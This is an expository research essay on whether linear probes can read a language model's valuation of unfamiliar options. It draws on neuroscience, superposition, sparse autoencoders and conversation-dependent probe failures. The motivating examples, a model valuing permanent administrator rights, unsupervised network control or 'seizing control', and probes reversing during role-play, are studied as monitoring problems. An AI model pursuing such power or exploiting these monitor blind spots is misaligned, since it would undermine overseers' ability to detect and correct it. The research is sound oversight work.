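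Even the 0.55 on LIBERO-Goal is only slightly above the 0.51 that DINOv2, a general image encoder that has never controlled a robot, reached on new tasks. A random projection, which involves no training, reached 0.39. Much of the signal therefore seems to describe the scene, such as how close the plate is to where it should be, rather than anything specific to the robot's policy. When the researchers changed the written instruction but kept the image, the probe scored the original instruction higher in only 53.7 per cent of cases, so its score depended little on what the robot was supposed to do.

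Within known tasks, the signal reflected more than elapsed time. When two moments came from the same task and time step, the probes ranked the one with the better outcome higher about 92 per cent of the time. The team also used a probe to choose among 16 possible next moves in a simulator. Success at pushing the plate was 44.3 per cent with this method, compared with 33.7 per cent for a random choice. But the team first tried out each move in the simulator and, if any completed the task there, considered only those, so some of the improvement may be due to that check and not to the probe. On a third task, opening a drawer, the method brought almost no improvement.

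### Before the agent chooses

Individual agents' preferences among new objects were mostly orderly, but researchers measured them only from behaviour, not from the agents' internal representations before each choice. The studies that did probe internal representations used familiar objects, or new tasks on which the probes did much worse.

Brown and Young could have combined the two with the agents they already had. Each agent's network had an actor and a critic that used the same layers to process the picture. A researcher could put a circle in the maze of an agent that had never faced one, record the critic's estimate and the activations, and then let the agent choose.

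Ramanauskas and Şimşek's 100 agents would make a harder test, because their training history doesn't indicate which ones will prefer the green line and which the yellow gem. If researchers could predict these preferences from the agents' activations, that would be evidence that a network's activations can reveal how it values something new.

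## Is the value there before the option appears?

A probe turns a neural network's activations into a score, and the network has activations for an option only once it has processed a picture, a description or some other input that represents it. To record how an agent's network responds to a circle, for example, researchers have to show it a circle. Likewise, until a language model reads something about lasting control of a computer network, it has no activations for that option that a probe could score.

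An option's value may be determined before the option appears, even if it isn't stored. A calculator's circuits determine that 738 × 46 will give 33,948 before anyone presses a key, although the machine doesn't store that number. A network or a brain could also compute an option's value when the option appears, using other things it has learned, or it could store the value beforehand and look it up. To get a stored value in advance, researchers have to find where it is. If the value is computed, they can find only the inputs and the rule for combining them, and must either do the calculation themselves or get the network to do it.

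### Describing the option in a test

The simplest way to get an option's value before the option appears is to have the model read a description of it. For example, a researcher can write a sentence offering the assistant permanent administrator rights, run the network to the end of the sentence, and apply the probe before the model writes anything, without actually granting the rights. This method has the most evidence behind it, because Mazeika and colleagues' probes and Gilg and colleagues' preference vector both use activations from descriptions. It also needs only one reading per option, whereas a utility score needs many comparisons. For this reason, Gilg and colleagues suggest that probes could be an efficient way to measure what models value, to the extent that they generalize.

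The method assumes that a description of an option puts the network in the same value-related state as the real option would. That is doubtful if the model can distinguish a test from a real offer. Even within tests, the score depends on the context as well as the description, since instructions and personas changed the preference vector's scores. The end of the user's message is still a sensible place to read the score, because Gilg and colleagues intervened on the activations there and found that those activations play an important causal role in the choice between two tasks, mainly in the middle layers.

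Descriptions also omit details. "Permanent administrator rights" doesn't specify whether anyone monitors the account or what the assistant could do with it, and the network may fill in these details differently from the researcher.

### Building the activations by hand

Researchers could skip the description and put the activations together themselves. They could then add permanence to an option and leave everything else unchanged, which is hard to do with words. Sparse autoencoders provide the parts, because they can also turn a list of feature strengths f back into approximate activations. In the notation of *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025), slightly simplified, these are

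x̂ = Df + c.

Here D contains the features' directions and c is a constant. A researcher can build activations for an option that no text has described by choosing the strengths f and applying this formula.

This works only if the network processes the result as it would activations it produced itself. Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) tested that assumption in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, using the smallest version of GPT-2, a 2019 language model. They took activations from an early layer, pushed them towards a target in 100 small steps, and recorded the step where the final layer's activations changed most sharply. The change comes sooner when the target is a real activation from another text than when it is a random point, so the timing indicates how closely a target resembles a real activation.

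| Target of the push | Average step of the sharpest change |
|---|---|
| Real activations from another text | 41.1 |
| Built from features, matching how often they occur and the angles between their directions | 43.5 |
| Built from features, matching only how often they occur | 49.6 |
| Random point | 52.5 |

Activations built by combining features without regard to the angles between them were closer to random points than to real activations. Matching the angles helped a lot, but those activations did worse on a second test, which looked at how small pushes away from an activation affect the final layer. Small pushes away from a real activation have little effect, as if the activation sat on a plateau. Even the best-matched built activations had less pronounced plateaus.

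Giglemiani and colleagues picked features by their statistics rather than their meaning, so a researcher who combined features that belong together might do better. But they did not try to read a value from the activations they built, and success in one layer of a small, old model would not guarantee success in a current one. Steering is a milder intervention than building an activation from scratch, because it adjusts activations that a real text has produced. The sensible effects of steering in Gemma therefore offer some encouragement for editing real activations, but less for building new ones.

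### Working from the weights

The autoencoder's equation also makes it possible to score features without running the network on anything new. Putting x̂ into the probe's formula gives

w·x̂ + b = f₁(w·d₁) + f₂(w·d₂) + … + a constant,

where d₁ and d₂ are the directions of the first two features. The product w·d₁ is the amount that one unit of the first feature adds to the predicted utility score. Suppose these products are 0.4 for system administration, 0.1 for permanence and −0.3 for the absence of a supervisor. An option with strengths of 2, 3 and 4 then scores 0.8 + 0.3 − 1.2 = −0.1, plus the constant.

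The probe would give the same score to hand-built activations with those strengths at the layer it reads. Building activations therefore gives a researcher new information only if they are inserted at an earlier layer and the network processes them further. Otherwise the network computes nothing, and the result depends on the researcher's guess about which features a real description would activate. For example, the network might have another feature, for seizing control, that becomes active only when the other three occur together. If its product with w is −2 and its strength is 3, it contributes −6 to the correct score of −6.1, and the researcher's sum leaves it out.

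This shortcut also depends on past inputs, because researchers fit both the probe and the autoencoder to recorded activations. A purer method would recover the rule V itself by tracing through the weights how the network computes value from its features. This would work only if people could understand the calculation well enough to carry it out. Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues did part of this when they edited their CoinRun agent's weights to make it blind to buzzsaws. But they had also studied its activations, and they weren't predicting the value of an unfamiliar object.

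### Foods that nobody had tasted

Building activations and working from the weights both depend on the components of a value existing before the option appears. The best-controlled evidence on whether the value itself exists by then comes from studies of human brains. An experimenter can ensure that a person has never tasted a particular food, but can hardly check everything a language model has read.

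Zhang and Coppin (2018), in *To What Extent Memory Could Contribute to Impaired Food Valuation and Choices*, distinguish between retrieving a value from memory and constructing it when it is needed. One of their examples of construction is an experiment in which the neuroscientist Helen Barron's team made 13 new foods from pairs of familiar ones, such as tea-jelly and a raspberry and avocado smoothie. Nineteen volunteers saw these foods without tasting or smelling them, then chose between them in a brain scanner. Activity in the medial frontal cortex, the part of the frontal lobes near the brain's midline, tracked the value of the food they chose.

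So the brain had a value for a food it had never experienced. To find out where this value came from, the team used repetition suppression (explained in detail in *Repetition suppression*, Barron, Garvert and Behrens, 2016). A scanner measures the average activity in cubes of brain tissue, typically 3 millimetres across, each containing more than 100,000 neurons. Two thoughts can therefore produce the same average while using different neurons. But neurons respond less to something they have just responded to. If the response to jelly is weaker after tea than after an unrelated food, thoughts of tea and jelly probably use some of the same neurons.

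Each volunteer learned which abstract shapes stood for two of the new foods and their four ingredients, then imagined each food when its shape appeared. Early in the session, the response to tea-jelly was weaker just after tea than just after avocado in the medial frontal cortex and in the hippocampus, a region important for memory. The brain apparently constructed its representation of tea-jelly by reactivating memories of tea and jelly. Tea also weakened the response to jelly on its own, as though imagining the combination had linked the two.

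The effect between a new food and its ingredients faded after the first third of the session, by which time the volunteers had imagined the foods many times. In a second group, who had each tasted the new foods once beforehand, the effect was weaker from the start, though the difference was clear only in the hippocampus and marginal in the medial frontal cortex. The signal for the value of the chosen food stayed just as strong. A likely explanation is that the brain first has to assemble a new food from its parts, but soon forms a representation of the whole that it can reuse. The brain may therefore lack a value for a new food only until the first encounter.

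Repetition suppression is indirect evidence. Barron and colleagues caution that expecting a repetition can also reduce the response, and that a region may show the effect only because it receives input from other regions that do. The method also shows that the ingredients are involved, but not how they are combined. The volunteers differed in how much they valued the combinations even though the team had chosen ingredients that each of them liked, so knowing that someone likes tea and likes jelly is not enough to predict what they will think of tea-jelly.

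### Monkeys and unseen combinations of dots

Bongioanni, Folloni and colleagues went further in *Activation and disruption of a neural mechanism for novel choice in monkeys* by interfering with the brain region involved. The monkeys chose between patterns of coloured dots, Bongioanni explains in an article for the University of Oxford. The colour showed how much juice was on offer, and the number of dots showed the probability of getting it. The team trained four macaques on some combinations of colour and number, then tested them on others they had never seen, according to The Oxford Scientist's *New insights from monkeys into how the brain makes decisions*.

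The monkeys worked out the values of the new combinations without further training. As they did, their medial frontal cortex represented the options by both amount and probability. The orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes, represented the values of specific objects. This helped to explain why experiments on people had mostly pointed to the medial frontal cortex and experiments on monkeys to the orbitofrontal cortex. The people had usually faced new options, while the monkeys had practised on the same ones for months. In primates, looking up a familiar value and computing a new one seem to depend on partly different areas.

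The team then used ultrasound to disrupt the medial frontal cortex, which alters brain activity for an hour or two without surgery. The monkeys' estimates of the new options changed, and they made less rewarding choices. Ultrasound aimed at neighbouring tissue didn't have this effect. Three members of the team interpret the result as a failure to combine the two attributes (Klein-Flügge, Bongioanni and Rushworth, 2022, *Medial and orbital frontal cortex in decision making and flexible behavior*). The experiment is stronger evidence that this region is needed for valuing new options than anyone has for the preference vector, since Gemma made almost all the same choices after Gilg and colleagues removed that vector.

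### A map of amount and probability

The medial frontal cortex may combine the attributes by treating them as positions on a map. Rats have "grid cells", neurons that fire at regularly spaced points as the animal crosses a room. Klein-Flügge and colleagues explain that these points form a triangular lattice, which a path can line up with in six directions. The combined activity of many grid cells therefore rises and falls six times as the direction of travel turns through a full circle. Researchers can look for the same sixfold pattern in a space with juice on one axis and probability on the other. Each option is a point in that space, and a choice between two options corresponds to the direction of the line joining them. Bongioanni and colleagues found such a pattern in their brain scans.

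Veselic, Muller and colleagues (2023) used electrodes to look for the sixfold pattern in two macaques. The monkeys learned five pictures that stood for amounts of juice and five that stood for probabilities. They were shown options that combined one picture of each kind only after this learning. In the lower part of the medial frontal cortex, the sixfold pattern appeared in the 0.3 seconds before the monkeys began to choose. Single neurons there showed the grid-like code in one cycle of a slow brain rhythm and the value of the chosen option in the next.

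That order would be expected if the brain first locates an option on the map and then works out its value. The evidence is suggestive at best. The pattern was clear in the average over 16 recording sessions, but only four sessions showed it on their own, and the signal for value in the following cycle was weak. The monkeys also used each set of pictures for several sessions, so most of the 25 possible combinations must have become familiar. However, a second set of recordings showed the same sixfold pattern.

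### Values that arrive early, and values that don't add up

Some values exist before anyone offers the option. Zhang and Coppin describe an experiment in which people saw neutral pictures in pairs and then learned that one picture from each pair came with money. Later, they tended to prefer the partners of the pictures that came with more money, although the partners had never earned them anything. Hippocampal activity while they learned about the money was related to this preference, so some of the value had probably spread to the partners before they had to choose. But they had already seen the partners, so their brains had something to attach the value to. It is harder to see where a brain or a network could store a value for a combination it has never represented.

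Studies of people with brain injuries suggest that some values are harder to construct than others. *Under construction*, a review by Vaidya and Fellows (2020), describes their own work with patients who had damage to the lower middle part of the frontal lobes. These patients could choose correctly between invented objects when an object's value was the sum of its parts' values, but they had trouble when the value depended on two parts occurring together. Adding up a network's features would also miss this second kind of value, as in the example of the feature for seizing control.

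### From brains to networks

The brain experiments make it plausible that a system can hold the components of a value and the rule for combining them, but have no value for a particular option until it encounters that option. Gemma's choices about mathematics problems involving cheese are consistent with this. Other networks would have to be tested directly, because brains and neural networks work so differently. A brain changes as it imagines tea-jelly over and over, whereas a language model's weights normally stay fixed while people use it, so the model has to compute the value of administrator rights again in each new conversation that mentions them.

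The options in these experiments were also relatively easy to value. The volunteers knew how tea and jelly taste, and the monkeys had learned what each colour and number of dots meant. On the four-grade scale of novelty, they were new combinations of known attributes, each within its familiar range. The monkeys never had to value an amount of juice far larger than any they had received, or an attribute they could not perceive.

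The researchers always measured the brain while the person or monkey was considering the option. The experiments therefore support describing an option to a network and reading its response, but they are no evidence that a researcher could read the value before describing the option.

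## Why can a probe that works on known options fail on new ones?

Researchers can get activations for an unfamiliar option by describing it to the network, but they still need a probe that turns those activations into the right score. They can only fit the probe to options they have tested, and many probes can fit those options equally well.

### What the tested options leave open

A linear probe gives an option with activations a the score w·a + b. Suppose u is a direction at right angles to the activations of every tested option, so that u·a = 0 for all of them. Then

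(w + u)·a + b = w·a + u·a + b = w·a + b,

and the probes w and w + u agree on every tested option. On a new option with activations a*, they differ by u·a*. Unless that number is zero, replacing u with 10u makes the gap ten times as large without changing any score on the tested options. Accuracy on those options therefore puts no limit on how wrong a probe can be about the new one.

Whenever the activations have more dimensions than there are options used to fit the probe, some directions are at right angles to all the activations in the fit. Gilg and colleagues fit their probe on 4,000 tasks, and Gemma's activations have 5,376 dimensions at each layer, so there are at least 1,376 independent directions of this kind.

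An example with two features shows the problem. Suppose a network represents an option's power p and its responsibility r (how far the assistant must answer to someone for the result) along separate directions, so its activations are (p, r). The two were equal in every past option. Editing a shared document had one unit of each and managing a database had three, and the network's choices gave these tasks scores of 1 and 3. The direction u = (1, −1) is at right angles to both tasks' activations. A new option gives the assistant lasting control of a computer network with nobody to answer to, so p = 10 and r = 0.

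| Weight on power | Weight on responsibility | Score for the database (3, 3) | Score for lasting control (10, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 3 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 3 | 5 |
| 0 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| −2 | 3 | 3 | −20 |

All four probes fit past options perfectly, and they would pass any held-out test in which power and responsibility stay equal. Diminishing value and interactions between features don't cause the problem here, because value is a weighted sum of the features.

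The fitting method determines which of these probes we get. Gilg and colleagues used ridge regression, which penalises large weights. Given k identical predictors, ridge regression gives each one 1/k of the weight it would get alone, as *Evaluation of the lasso and the elastic net in genome-wide association studies* explains. Ridge regression would therefore produce the second row and predict a score of 5, however the network values power without responsibility. It also gives no weight to any direction along which the tested options did not vary. This is a sensible default, but it assumes that whatever stayed constant in the tests doesn't matter.

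Real features are rarely exactly equal, so the choices usually favour some weights over others, though perhaps only slightly. The probe's direction can therefore depend heavily on the mix of tasks. When Gilg and colleagues refitted their probe without Alpaca, which had supplied a quarter of the tasks, its direction turned by about 45 degrees, even though the new scores for the remaining tasks still correlated at 0.931 with the old ones.

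One safe option with two units of power and one of responsibility would distinguish the four probes, because they would score it 2, 1.5, 1 and −1. But to design that test, researchers have to realise that power and responsibility are the features to vary separately.

### Truth and what the user expects

Probes for truth have failed in much the same way. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) fitted probes to a 70-billion-parameter Llama model's activations on five kinds of true and false statements: definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. A probe fitted to any one kind worked well on the others.

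The team then tried two kinds of lie. In the first, the model gave up its original answer to a science question to agree with a user who claimed expertise, such as a doctorate in mathematics. In the second, the prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest, so the user expected false statements. On both, the probes' AUC fell to about 0.55, barely better than guessing. A probe fitted to the second kind of lie had an AUC of only 0.28 on the ordinary statements, so it usually ranked false ones above true ones.

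Truth and the user's expectations usually go together, as power and responsibility do in the example. When the truth differed from what the user expected, the probes stopped working. But a single probe fitted to all the kinds of data at once did well on every kind. So one direction could capture how the model represented truth, but the narrower data had not been enough to find it.

*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports that truth probes for different tasks point in very different directions and transfer only when aligned, and treats this as evidence against a universal representation of truth. Ying and colleagues' result shows that this inference is unsafe. Likewise, if a preference probe failed on a new kind of option, the network might still represent that option's value in the same way as it represents the values of known options.

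### More features than dimensions

In the example, power and responsibility each had a separate direction. But language models probably represent far more features than they have dimensions (this is called superposition), so many feature directions must overlap.

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, describe what this does to a probe. Suppose a probe with weights b is meant to measure one feature. If the active features have strengths z₁, z₂ and so on, and directions a₁, a₂ and so on, its output is

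z₁(b·a₁) + z₂(b·a₂) + …

Ideally, the dot product b·a of the probe's direction b and a feature's direction a is 1 for the intended feature and 0 for all the others. If b·a isn't 0 for another active feature, that feature adds an error, called interference. So a network can store features linearly even though no linear probe can read them all accurately.

Suppose, for example, that a network has only two dimensions but represents three features, power, permanence and secrecy, along directions 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). Each feature's strength ranges from 0 to 1, and no option has more than two of the features. Researchers have tested options that combine power with permanence, but none that combine power with secrecy. They fit a probe whose output is the first activation plus 0.58 times the second.

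| Option | Activations | True power | Probe's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power 0.6, permanence 1 | (0.1, 0.87) | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Power 0.1 only | (0.1, 0) | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Power 0.6, secrecy 1 | (0.1, −0.87) | 0.6 | −0.4 |

The probe measures power correctly in every option without secrecy but gets the sign wrong when secrecy is present. No other linear probe can measure power correctly in all three options, because the activations in the second row lie halfway between those in the first and third. A linear probe's output at a halfway point is always the average of its outputs at the two ends, so a probe that correctly outputs 0.6 for the first and third options must also output 0.6 for the second, whose true power is 0.1.

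If we plot options by their features, a flat boundary separates those with power above 0.5 from the rest, but if we plot them by their activations, the boundary has to bend around the middle option. A nonlinear method can follow the bend because each set of activations could have come from only one combination of at most two features.

### Leaving out a pair of features

Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, ran this kind of test on artificial data with known features and directions. In the simplest version, the training data paired feature 1 with feature 2 and feature 2 with feature 3, while the test data paired feature 1 with feature 3. The probe had to tell whether feature 1 was above half strength. Because feature 1 always appeared with feature 2 in training, a probe could do well by tracking feature 2 instead, but this shortcut failed on the test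 pair.

Larger versions used up to 10,000 features. Feature 1 appeared only with features from the first half of the list in training, and only with features from the second half in the test. With up to 500 features, a linear probe was right about 83 per cent of the time on the left-out combinations. A nonlinear method was given the true directions and searched for a small set of features that would explain each set of activations. It was right about 97 per cent of the time, so the activations still contained the information that the linear probe missed.

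The team also used bounds from Garg and colleagues and from earlier work to estimate how many dimensions nonlinear and linear recovery need. With m features, k of them active at once, nonlinear recovery takes roughly k ln(m/k) dimensions, and linear recovery takes roughly (k²/ln k) × ln(m/k). For a million features with 100 active, that is about 920 dimensions for nonlinear recovery and about 20,000 for linear recovery. A typical language model has 4,096 dimensions per layer, which is more than enough for nonlinear recovery but far too few for linear recovery.

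These numbers leave out the constants in the bounds, so they are rough. The figure of 20,000 is also for a worst case, in which linear probes have to recover all million features in every possible combination. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, proves a more favourable result for any single combination. If the features' directions are random, linear recovery very probably works once the number of dimensions reaches

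(2k/ε²) ln(2m/δ),

where ε is the largest acceptable error, δ is the chance of failure, and there is no noise. This grows with k rather than k². But with 100 active features out of a million, errors of up to 0.5 and a 1 per cent chance of failure, it still comes to about 15,000. At this size, the constants matter as much as the difference between k and k².

Trained networks don't place their features at random either. Vompa notes that features often found together, such as "Christmas" and "December", can have similar directions, so each makes the other easier to detect. "Christmas" doesn't make "July" easier to detect in this way, because the two rarely occur together. Lasting control with no supervisor may be a similarly unusual combination.

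Probing for preference is easier than the task assumed in the bounds, because the probe needs to recover only one quantity. A network that relied heavily on value could represent it along a direction that mostly doesn't overlap with those of other features. We don't know whether language models do this.

### Why unpacking the features hasn't solved it

A natural response is to separate the activations into features and then apply weights to those features. Sparse autoencoders are the usual tool for this. The encoder multiplies the activations by a matrix and sets weak results to zero, which leaves a short list of active features, and the decoder rebuilds the activations from that list. Training adjusts both parts so that the rebuilt activations match the originals while few features are active. Researchers don't specify the features in advance.

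In Barin-Pacela and colleagues' tests on left-out combinations, sparse autoencoders gave no consistent advantage over a probe on the raw activations. To find out why, the team kept an autoencoder's directions but replaced its encoder with the slower search that had worked well with the true directions. This hardly helped, because the autoencoder had learned the wrong directions. More training data didn't correct them. An older method of learning directions worked well with a few hundred features but also failed with 5,000.

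Correlated features are one reason autoencoders learn wrong directions. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) trained autoencoders with room for only one of two features. When the second feature occurred only together with the first, the autoencoder mixed some of the second into its direction for the first. When the two tended not to occur together, it mixed in a negative amount. Training produces this mixing because it reduces the error in reconstructing the activations. An autoencoder with room for responsibility but not for power could therefore learn a "responsibility" feature that also partly measures power. In real language models, the team found less mixing in larger autoencoders, but the largest, with 65,536 features, still had some.

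Larger autoencoders are more prone to a different error, called absorption. Chanin and colleagues give the example of a feature for American cities that fails to activate for New York and Detroit because those cities have their own features. Similarly, a general "power" feature might stay inactive for administrator rights if the autoencoder had a separate feature for them. A researcher who looked only at the general feature would conclude that an option granting administrator rights brought no power.

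Probes fail on left-out combinations of concepts in the artificial data, but nobody has yet shown that they do so in language models. Barin-Pacela and colleagues say that no public text dataset withholds known combinations of concepts. Methods that perform very differently on new combinations can score almost the same on familiar ones. On ordinary classification tasks with the language model Gemma-2-2B, a linear probe on the raw activations averaged 95.6 per cent, a sparse autoencoder 94.6, and the search with learned directions 95.8.

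### Accurate probes on random networks

A probe can also be accurate because the network computes so many different quantities from its input that some combination of them happens to give the right answer. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt showed this in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026), using a small network with random weights. Its input was a scrambled version of two hidden numbers. Once the network was about 100 units wide, a linear probe could recover both numbers almost perfectly, although the network had learned nothing.

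The researchers propose three further tests to tell such a network from one whose activations are organised around the quantities of interest:

- **Reverse predictivity.** Instead of predicting the hidden quantities from the activations, predict the activations from the quantities. If the quantities account for only a small share of the variation in the activations, most of what the network represents is something else.
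- **Spectral concentration.** Find the directions along which the activations vary most, and check how far the hidden quantities predict an option's position along them.
- **Transfer.** Fit the probe under one condition and test it under another in which the same quantities vary.

With random weights, the small network had an R² of about 0.2 on the reverse test. Training it to output the two numbers raised this to 0.78, and adding a penalty on large weights raised it to 0.99. An ordinary probe was essentially perfect in all three cases.

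Kutluozen and colleagues then applied the tests to vision models. They drew cartoon scenes in two styles, underwater and Wild West, each with four people and two animals, and tried to recover the characters' positions. The table gives the results for DINOv3-B/16, a model trained on unlabelled images, and for the same architecture with random weights.

| Test | Trained | Random weights |
|---|---|---|
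| Ordinary probe (R²) | 0.88 | 0.33 |
| Reverse predictivity (R²) | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| Spectral concentration, top 32 directions (R²) | 0.17 | 0.02 |
| Probe in the same style (correlation) | 0.91 | 0.51 |
| Probe in the other style (correlation) | 0.65 | 0.23 |

With a better-chosen penalty, the ordinary probe reached 0.66 on the random network, so the difference is smaller than the first row suggests. The trained model clearly represents positions better than the random one, but positions account for a modest part of its activations. All six vision transformers tested on these scenes scored higher than their random versions on reverse predictivity. Results on other artificial image sets were mixed, and in two the trained model had the better ordinary probe but the lower reverse predictivity.

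A low score on the first two tests would be weak evidence against a preference probe. A language model has to represent grammar, facts and much else, so value could account for a tiny share of its activations and still determine its choices. The transfer test is more relevant. In the vision results, the probe's outputs in the new style still correlated with the true positions, but their scale was so far off that R² fell as low as −58.8. After the team rescaled the outputs using half of the new scenes, R² was 0.16 in one direction and 0.31 in the other. A preference probe with the same fault could rank dangerous options correctly against each other and still be badly wrong about whether the network would prefer any of them to summarising a report.

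### Why some probes transfer anyway

A probe need not fail on new options, since the preference vector worked on left-out topics. The derivation proves only that results on tested options cannot rule out failure. A probe fails only if the new option's activations extend along a direction that the tests did not constrain and the probe's weight on that direction is wrong.

Varied tests make this less likely. Across 13 topics, power and responsibility will sometimes occur separately, and so will many other pairs of features that no researcher thought to separate. Variety also helps if the network combines an option's features into an overall evaluation before the layer the probe uses. Length or difficulty may predict choices as well as that evaluation does on a narrow set of tasks, but the evaluation may be the only direction that predicts well throughout a wide set, so the fit will tend to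 find it. The probe could then be right about an option with an unfamiliar mix of features, if the network evaluates that option in the same way.

This would explain why Gilg and colleagues' first probe worked on left-out topics while the later ones, at right angles to it, did not. It would also explain why truth probes improved so much when the team fitted them to every kind of data. But the explanation covers only features that vary in the tests. If every tested task leaves the assistant under supervision, adding more topics won't show how the network values an option that removes that supervision.

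### Matching checks to failures

Different grades of novelty expose a probe to different errors.

| Grade | How the probe can fail | Check |
|---|---|---|
| New example | It has picked up accidents of the particular options in the fit | Test it on other options of the same kinds |
| New combination | Features that used to go together come apart, or features that never met interfere | Leave out every option that joins two chosen features |
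| Out-of-range option | Value levels off, or a small error grows with the strength of a feature | Fit it to weak cases and test it on the strongest safe ones |
| New feature | The activations are the same with and without the property | Compare the activations for two options that differ only in that property |

An error of 0.02 in the probe's weight on power shifts the score by only 0.02 when an option brings one unit of power, but by 2 when it brings 100. If the network later learns a new feature, it may represent that feature along a direction that no tested option used. Ridge regression will have given that direction no weight.

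Researchers can also compare probes that fit the tested options about equally well but give the new option the highest and lowest possible scores. In the example with power and responsibility, a range from −20 to 10 would show that the tests had not determined the new option's score. Refitting the same ridge regression to the same data would not help, because it always gives the same answer. More flexible methods can have a similar problem. *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* (2026) explains that classifiers trained separately on one fixed network's activations tend to converge on similar decisions unless they are trained to differ.

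Models in a group can agree with each other and still be wrong. *Nothing to Disagree About* (2026) reports on a group of models that predict the results of actions from a fixed image encoder's features. After ten steps of unfamiliar actions, their error was 2.6 times as large as on familiar ones, but their disagreement was only 1.2 times as large. After 50 steps, they disagreed less than on familiar actions.

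When probes disagree, researchers can use the disagreement to choose the next test. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) reviews this long-established strategy. Researchers could search a large set of safe options for the one on which the probes differ most, offer it to the network, and discard the probes that predicted the wrong choice.

The angle between the probes' directions is less informative, because w and w + u can point in very different directions and still agree on every tested option. In *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026) compare a probe with a second one fitted to the new data, using a measure that counts only the directions along which the new data vary. Across several models and subjects, this measure accounted for at least 93 per cent of the variation in how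 well probes transferred, while the ordinary angle accounted for as little as 6 per cent. But fitting the second probe requires the network's choices about the new kind of option, which researchers cannot safely collect if those options are dangerous.

Tests on left-out combinations don't face that obstacle if the combination itself is harmless. Researchers could fit a preference probe after leaving out every task that both gives the assistant access to a system and lets it work unobserved. They could then test the probe on those tasks, using an isolated computer with nothing of value on it. This is stricter than leaving out a topic, because the same combination can occur in many topics.

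The last check is whether the probe's direction causally affects the network's choice of a new option. If it does, adding it at the words that describe the option should change the choice about as much as it does for familiar options. Researchers can also change one disputed feature of the description, such as adding a supervisor while leaving the power the same, and see whether the score and the choice move together. These tests are needed even when a probe predicts well, because the direction that transfers best may not be the one the network uses. In the truth experiments by Ying and colleagues, steering along the direction that worked for every kind of statement made the model's answers slightly worse, while steering along narrower directions improved them.

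## Does the reading hold in another role, or when the option is real?

Most tests so far varied the option but presented it in a short request, in an otherwise empty conversation. A real offer of lasting control over a network would probably come in the middle of a long job, after the assistant had processed hundreds of messages and taken on some role. The role can matter a great deal. Gilg and colleagues' probe predicted little when Gemma played an evil character, and it failed on the sadistic model they had trained from Qwen. An ordinary-looking conversation can also disrupt a probe's readings.

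### Opposite day

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, worked mainly with Gemma-3-27B, the model that Gilg and colleagues had steered. They collected yes/no questions such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?" and answered each one both "Yes" and "No". They recorded the network's activations as it processed the answer, then fitted a linear probe to separate true answers from false ones. Nothing came before the question in these conversations.

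To track the probe over a conversation, they used a margin. If s is the probe's output for an answer, then

margin = sum over all questions of (s(true answer) − s(false answer)).

A question adds 3 to the margin if the output is 2 for the true answer and −1 for the false one, and it adds −3 if the outputs are reversed.

The team then had a user announce that it was opposite day and ask for the opposite of every real answer. Two examples followed, and in one the assistant agreed that the Earth is larger than the sun. The margin on held-out questions shrank after the announcement and turned negative after the examples, so the probe scored false answers as more factual than true ones. A direction for ethics, which the team had found in the same way, also reversed. Gemma itself got 99.0 per cent of the general questions right in an empty conversation and 11.8 per cent on opposite day. Qwen3-14B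 showed the same reversals, though less cleanly.

The probe may have learned only which answer the assistant is supposed to give, normally the true one. So the team refitted it on ordinary and opposite-day versions of the questions together. They found a direction that did well on this mixture, which required separating true from false in both settings.

### Topics under discussion

Lampinen and colleagues then tested the refitted probe on two longer conversations. In one, taken from an earlier publication, a user and a model discuss whether the model is conscious. In the other, the model praises the spiritual power of chakras and ends up describing itself as a god. They replayed both scripts as if Gemma had written the assistant's part.

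The margin for general questions stayed roughly the same throughout. The margin for questions about the topic under discussion became negative, even though the team had designed the probe to resist this kind of reversal. Gemma's answers followed a similar pattern.

| Questions | Correct in an empty conversation | Correct after the conversation |
|---|---|---|
| General facts, before and after the consciousness script | 99.0% | 95.0% |
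| The model's consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% |
| General facts, before and after the chakra script | 99.0% | 95.0% |
| Chakras | 77.8% | 0% |

The consciousness result is easier to explain away than the chakra result because it depends on treating "no" as the correct answer to questions like "Do you experience qualia?", which some philosophers would dispute.

The margin reversed in much the same way when the team held the consciousness conversation with Gemma itself instead of having it read a script. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model, one claiming to be conscious and the other denying it, the margin swung back and forth as the network processed each side. Science fiction stories had much less effect, even one about a language model named Gemma that becomes conscious. The margin also reversed in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma but hardly changed in the 4-billion-parameter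 version.

A researcher checking whether a probe still worked late in a conversation would naturally test it on cases with known answers. Here the probe would have been right about general facts but backwards on questions about the conversation's topic. Similarly, late in a discussion of whether AI systems deserve autonomy, a preference probe might score algebra problems and summaries correctly but administrator rights incorrectly.

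### A failed probe or a changed evaluation?

The probe may have failed, with the network still representing the true answer along some other direction. Alternatively, the probe may work, and the network may now evaluate the claims differently because it is playing a character who accepts them.

The original probe failed on opposite day, but a refitted one could still separate true from false, so the activations still held that information. In the longer conversations, a changed evaluation seems more likely to me than another probe failure, because Gemma's answers reversed along with the probe's output.

 

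Lampinen and colleagues also favour role-play over a change in the model's beliefs as the explanation. But they did not fit a probe to data from these conversations, so there may be a direction that stayed stable throughout.

A truth probe can be checked against facts outside the network. If it scores "the Earth is larger than the sun" as factual, it is wrong whatever role the network is playing. Preferences have no such outside standard. If an assistant in a certain role would take the administrator rights, a high score for that option in that role is correct, even if it is alarming.

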